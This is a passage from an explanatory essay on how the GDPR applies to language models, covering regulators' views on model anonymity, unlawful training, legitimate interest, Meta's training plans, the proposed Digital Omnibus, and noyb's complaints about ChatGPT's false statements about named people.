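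Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI) has also sought a middle position. When it opened a public consultation in July 2025, it stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data, word for word or in substance (BfDI, 2025). Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results in January 2026. The consultation drew 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. One sixth of respondents argued that language models are never anonymous, and another sixth that they always are. The other two thirds wanted the question decided case by case, based on risk. Public bodies also disagreed with each other. One wrote that a model is always anonymous because it is abstract mathematics, while another wrote that it treats no model as anonymous.

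Respondents also disagreed about how likely extraction is. About 37% called the risk real or high, and 27% called it low, in some cases because they thought only data about public figures would be extracted. These are the opinions of people who chose to take part, so they are weak evidence of the actual risk. The two officials did note that the "always anonymous" view contradicts the EDPB's opinion.

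In December 2025 the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities (DSK) responded to the European Commission's reform plans. It said in *DSGVO-Reform* (2025) that the law needs rules for personal data in the development, training and operation of AI models.

### What happens to a model trained unlawfully?

Suppose an authority finds that the American company had no legal basis for training its model on Katrin's forum post. The EDPB considers three situations.

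In the simplest case, the model retains personal data and the company that trained it also runs the chatbot. The authority can fine the company and order it to delete the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. It may consider how serious the breach was, how much personal data was involved, what deletion would cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. An order to delete the data also stops the company from using them later.

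Without such an order, the breach does not automatically make the chatbot unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run it, the authority should count the unlawful training against the company in the balancing test. National law may be stricter, and the board cites an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. Hamburg would hold the company responsible for the training but would not treat the breach as affecting the lawfulness of its later use of the model. On Hamburg's reasoning, an order to erase personal data could cover the scraped pages but not the parameters, which contain none.

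The gap is wider when a bank uses the American company's model in its customer helpdesk. The EDPB expects the bank to have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. The bank should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check has to be. A developer's declaration under the AI Act that its system complies with data protection law can count in the bank's favour but is not conclusive. If the bank relies on legitimate interest, its balancing exercise should also consider the unlawful training and any filters that stop the model from outputting personal data.

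Hamburg holds only the developer responsible for the training, and the bank has to comply with the GDPR only for the helpdesk's inputs and outputs. Rosenthal would hold the bank responsible for an earlier breach only if that breach continues in personal data the bank processes. Businesses have good reason to prefer either view to the EDPB's, since a bank can rarely inspect the data used to train a model it has bought. But if buyers never had to ask how a model was trained, a developer could sell an unlawfully trained model as easily as a lawful one.

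The EDPB and Hamburg agree on the outcome when the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to operating the model, provided this involves no personal data. The unlawful training does not affect the model's later use, although the authority can still act against the developer for it. If the bank's customers type in their names and account details, the GDPR covers that processing separately. However, Hamburg considers every language model anonymous from the start, whereas the EDPB requires evidence that the particular model is anonymous, not just a company's assertion.

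## May companies train on personal data without consent, and what can people demand of them?

European regulators accept that a company can train a model on personal data without consent, provided it passes the three-step test for legitimate interest. The GDPR does not rank consent above the other five legal bases. Consent is also hardly practical for scraped text, because the company would have to find and contact everyone the text mentions.

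### How the three steps apply to training

The first step is rarely an obstacle. The EDPB gives "developing the service of a conversational agent to assist users" as an example of an interest that may qualify. The interest has to be lawful, so a training plan that infringed copyright could fail this step.

The second step depends on how much personal data the company needs. If a model that involves no personal data would serve the purpose, the training is unnecessary and the company fails the test. Otherwise an authority considers whether the amount is proportionate. Technical safeguards can help, such as replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones before training. The EDPB thinks this suits language models, because what the text says about a particular person often doesn't matter for training.

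Most of the EDPB's guidance concerns the third step, the balancing exercise. The table sorts its main factors by the side they tend to favour.

| Factor | Favours the developer | Favours the people in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Source | People made the data public themselves or gave them to the company | The company scraped the data without people's knowledge or against their wishes |
| Kind of data | Little about anyone's private life | Finances, location or other highly private matters |
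| Expectations | People use the company's service and know about the training | People have no link to the company, or don't know the data are online |
| Safeguards | The company skips sensitive websites and those that refuse scraping | The company does only what the law already requires |
| Opt-outs | Anyone can refuse before training starts, without giving a reason | People have no practical chance to refuse before training |

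No single factor decides the outcome. A company also cannot assume that people expect the training because its privacy policy mentions it.

For Katrin, the violin teacher in Tartu, the result may differ from page to page. Her school put her name and telephone number online so that strangers could find her. But she wrote her forum post years ago for other people with tendonitis, and could hardly have expected a chatbot company to use it. Even if she had, legitimate interest alone would not cover the health data in that post, because legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9.

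### Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts

In June 2024 Meta was preparing to train its models on its European users' posts. noyb complained to the Austrian authority on 6 June, and Meta soon agreed with its lead authority, the Irish regulator, to postpone the training. The Austrian authority then rejected noyb's request for an urgent procedure, partly because Meta had already stopped, according to noyb's case log, *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

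Meta went ahead in May 2025 with training its AI on adults' public posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. noyb objected that Meta should ask users for consent instead of leaving them to opt out. A German consumer association applied for an injunction, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. When it balanced that interest against users' rights, it gave weight to the posts already being public and to users being able to object or make them private.

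This reasoning fits the EDPB's factors well for a user who has read Meta's notices. It is less convincing for someone named in a friend's public post, who may have no account and never see a notice. The court ruled in summary proceedings, so it did not make a final decision on whether the training was lawful.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data could fall outside the GDPR, making such data easier to use for training, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the promised savings from the whole package, which also covers cookies, at 5 billion euros by 2029.

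In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they thought went further than the case law of the EU Court of Justice. The member states also want to keep the existing definition, and would instead have the EDPB help with guidance on pseudonymisation.

The article on AI remains, now numbered 88bis. It would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Many companies already do this, but its legality is disputed, and the article would give it a firmer legal basis.

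noyb objects in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that such processing would become lawful "automatically". This seems exaggerated, since the proposed article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing exercise. Its criticism of the safeguards is stronger. The member states added references to the right to object and to companies' general duty to organise their compliance, but both already apply.

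None of this was law in early December 2026, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. A separate part of the Omnibus, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. It did not change the rules on legitimate interest or the definition of personal data.

### What happens when someone objects or asks for a copy

When a company relies on legitimate interest, people's right to object is conditional, so the EDPB treats an unconditional opt-out as an extra safeguard. It also suggests leaving some time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can use their rights. An objection after training does not change the finished model.

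The EDPB suggests that companies that scrape personal data offer an opt-out list, which people can join even before the company collects anything. The list helps only those who know that the company exists and may scrape pages about them.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes what came of one request to OpenAI. On 17 June 2023, someone asked the company for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used to train its models, the legal basis for using it, and the names of those it had got the data from or shared it with. The person was dissatisfied with the answer and complained in October to the Dutch authority, which passed the complaint to the Irish commission in April 2024.

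The Irish authority wrote to OpenAI that September. In October, 16 months after the original request, OpenAI sent the person a copy of the data it held and information about training, retention and data sharing. The person replied that the system still did not make their data easily accessible, and objected to training on data about them.

OpenAI then explained that its training data are unstructured and not linked to particular identities. It does not have the kind of index that a search engine uses to look someone up. It can search for an identifier that it has verified, such as an email address, but this would miss other passages about the same person. It searched for this person's email address and found nothing. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

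A search for Katrin's email address would miss a concert review that gives only her name. OpenAI's promise to filter is useful, but it covers only data that the company can recognise as hers and only models it has not yet trained.

The Irish authority asked the person to say if they were unhappy with the outcome. It received no reply, so it treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn, and signed the record on 9 May 2025. It did not rule on whether OpenAI's answer satisfied the GDPR.

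### noyb's two complaints about false output

In the first complaint, a public figure asked ChatGPT for his own birthday and repeatedly got a wrong date. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying correction was impossible. The company could filter answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. noyb complained to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024, relying on the accuracy principle in Article 5 and the rights of access and rectification in Articles 15 and 16.

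noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) sets out the remedies it sought. It asked the authority to investigate, make OpenAI answer the man's request for access, bring the processing into line with the law, and impose a fine. OpenAI had told the man nothing about what data it processed, where they came from or who received them.

According to Christakis's *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (2024), OpenAI also argued in its defence that blocking all information about a public figure would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed.

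The Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement. In June 2024 OpenAI sent the man a reply to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete. The authority decided in September that the case was not solely Austria's to handle, and by January 2025 it was with a complaint-handling unit in Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in December 2025, and no decision appears to have been published since.

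The second complaint concerns a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children.

noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, again under the accuracy principle. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), it wants an order for OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine. OpenAI responded that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained online search and become more accurate, as BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports. noyb confirms that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but fears that the false information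 may remain in the system.

Ireland had become the lead authority in this case by June 2025. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen, 2026) reports that Ireland was still handling the complaint in October 2026. noyb also keeps a log of the case.

### Does the law require a chatbot to tell the truth about people?

noyb's answer is strict. One of its lawyers, Maartje de Graaf, said that a system that cannot produce accurate and transparent results cannot be used to generate data about individuals. In noyb's view, a notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" does not change that.

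The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT took a similar position in May 2024, saying that a company cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by arguing that compliance is technically impossible. It said that measures to make users aware of the chatbot's limits are useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce called its views preliminary, as Cross-Border Data Forum points out, and they do not decide either complaint.

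Christakis replies that the accuracy principle developed for records that organisations keep about people. A language model predicts likely words and has no file on Holmen to correct, so applying the principle in the traditional way may be "neither feasible nor appropriate". He sees the warnings as "explainers" that teach users how the system works.

Christakis thinks the level of accuracy the law requires should depend on what people use the system for. He takes an example from the UK's data protection authority: a tool that summarises customer complaints must be accurate about real people, while one that invents plots for games need not be. Fining a company whenever its chatbot gets a celebrity's birthday wrong might make AI less useful and less widely used in the EU. Christakis does not claim that a strict accuracy requirement would rule out chatbots altogether.

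His account of how language models work explains why errors occur, but someone who reads the false claim that Holmen killed his children sees a statement about a named man and learns nothing about the probabilities behind it. Even the Hamburg authority, which thinks people's rights do not apply to the model itself, accepts that they apply to its output.

Some invented statements may fall outside the law. Meyerdierks and Jansen argue that whether a hallucination is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A story in which Katrin fights a dragon would presumably not count. The answer about Holmen looked factual because it included real details and a prison sentence.

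The warnings are a weak defence in Holmen's case. They help users who check the answer, but he cannot control whether his neighbours do. He told noyb he was most scared that someone could believe it.

The GDPR requires companies to take only reasonable steps against inaccurate data, so it matters what a company could have done. Christakis writes that a system can detect that a question concerns a private person and decline to answer, check whether that person has asked for removal, or look up the facts online. He also thinks companies could do more to avoid confident but false statements about people.

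By this standard, Holmen has a strong case. Blocking answers about a private individual deprives the public of little, and the harm from falsely saying he was convicted of murder is obvious. The birthday case is harder, because a complete block would also remove true and useful information about a public figure. A chatbot could instead say that it does not know his birthday, and Christakis expects that future filters may be able to remove a single false detail.

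noyb is on weaker ground when it says that false information "still remains in the system" after a block. As Meyerdierks and Jansen explain, a hallucination is newly generated text, not a copy of an error in the training data. The story about Holmen may never have existed in the model in any form that OpenAI could delete. It could still enter a later one, because ChatGPT by default uses conversations for training.

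The Irish authority will have to deal with these arguments. It has noyb's two complaints and the question of ChatGPT's accuracy that Italy referred to it, and it has not published a decision on any of them.
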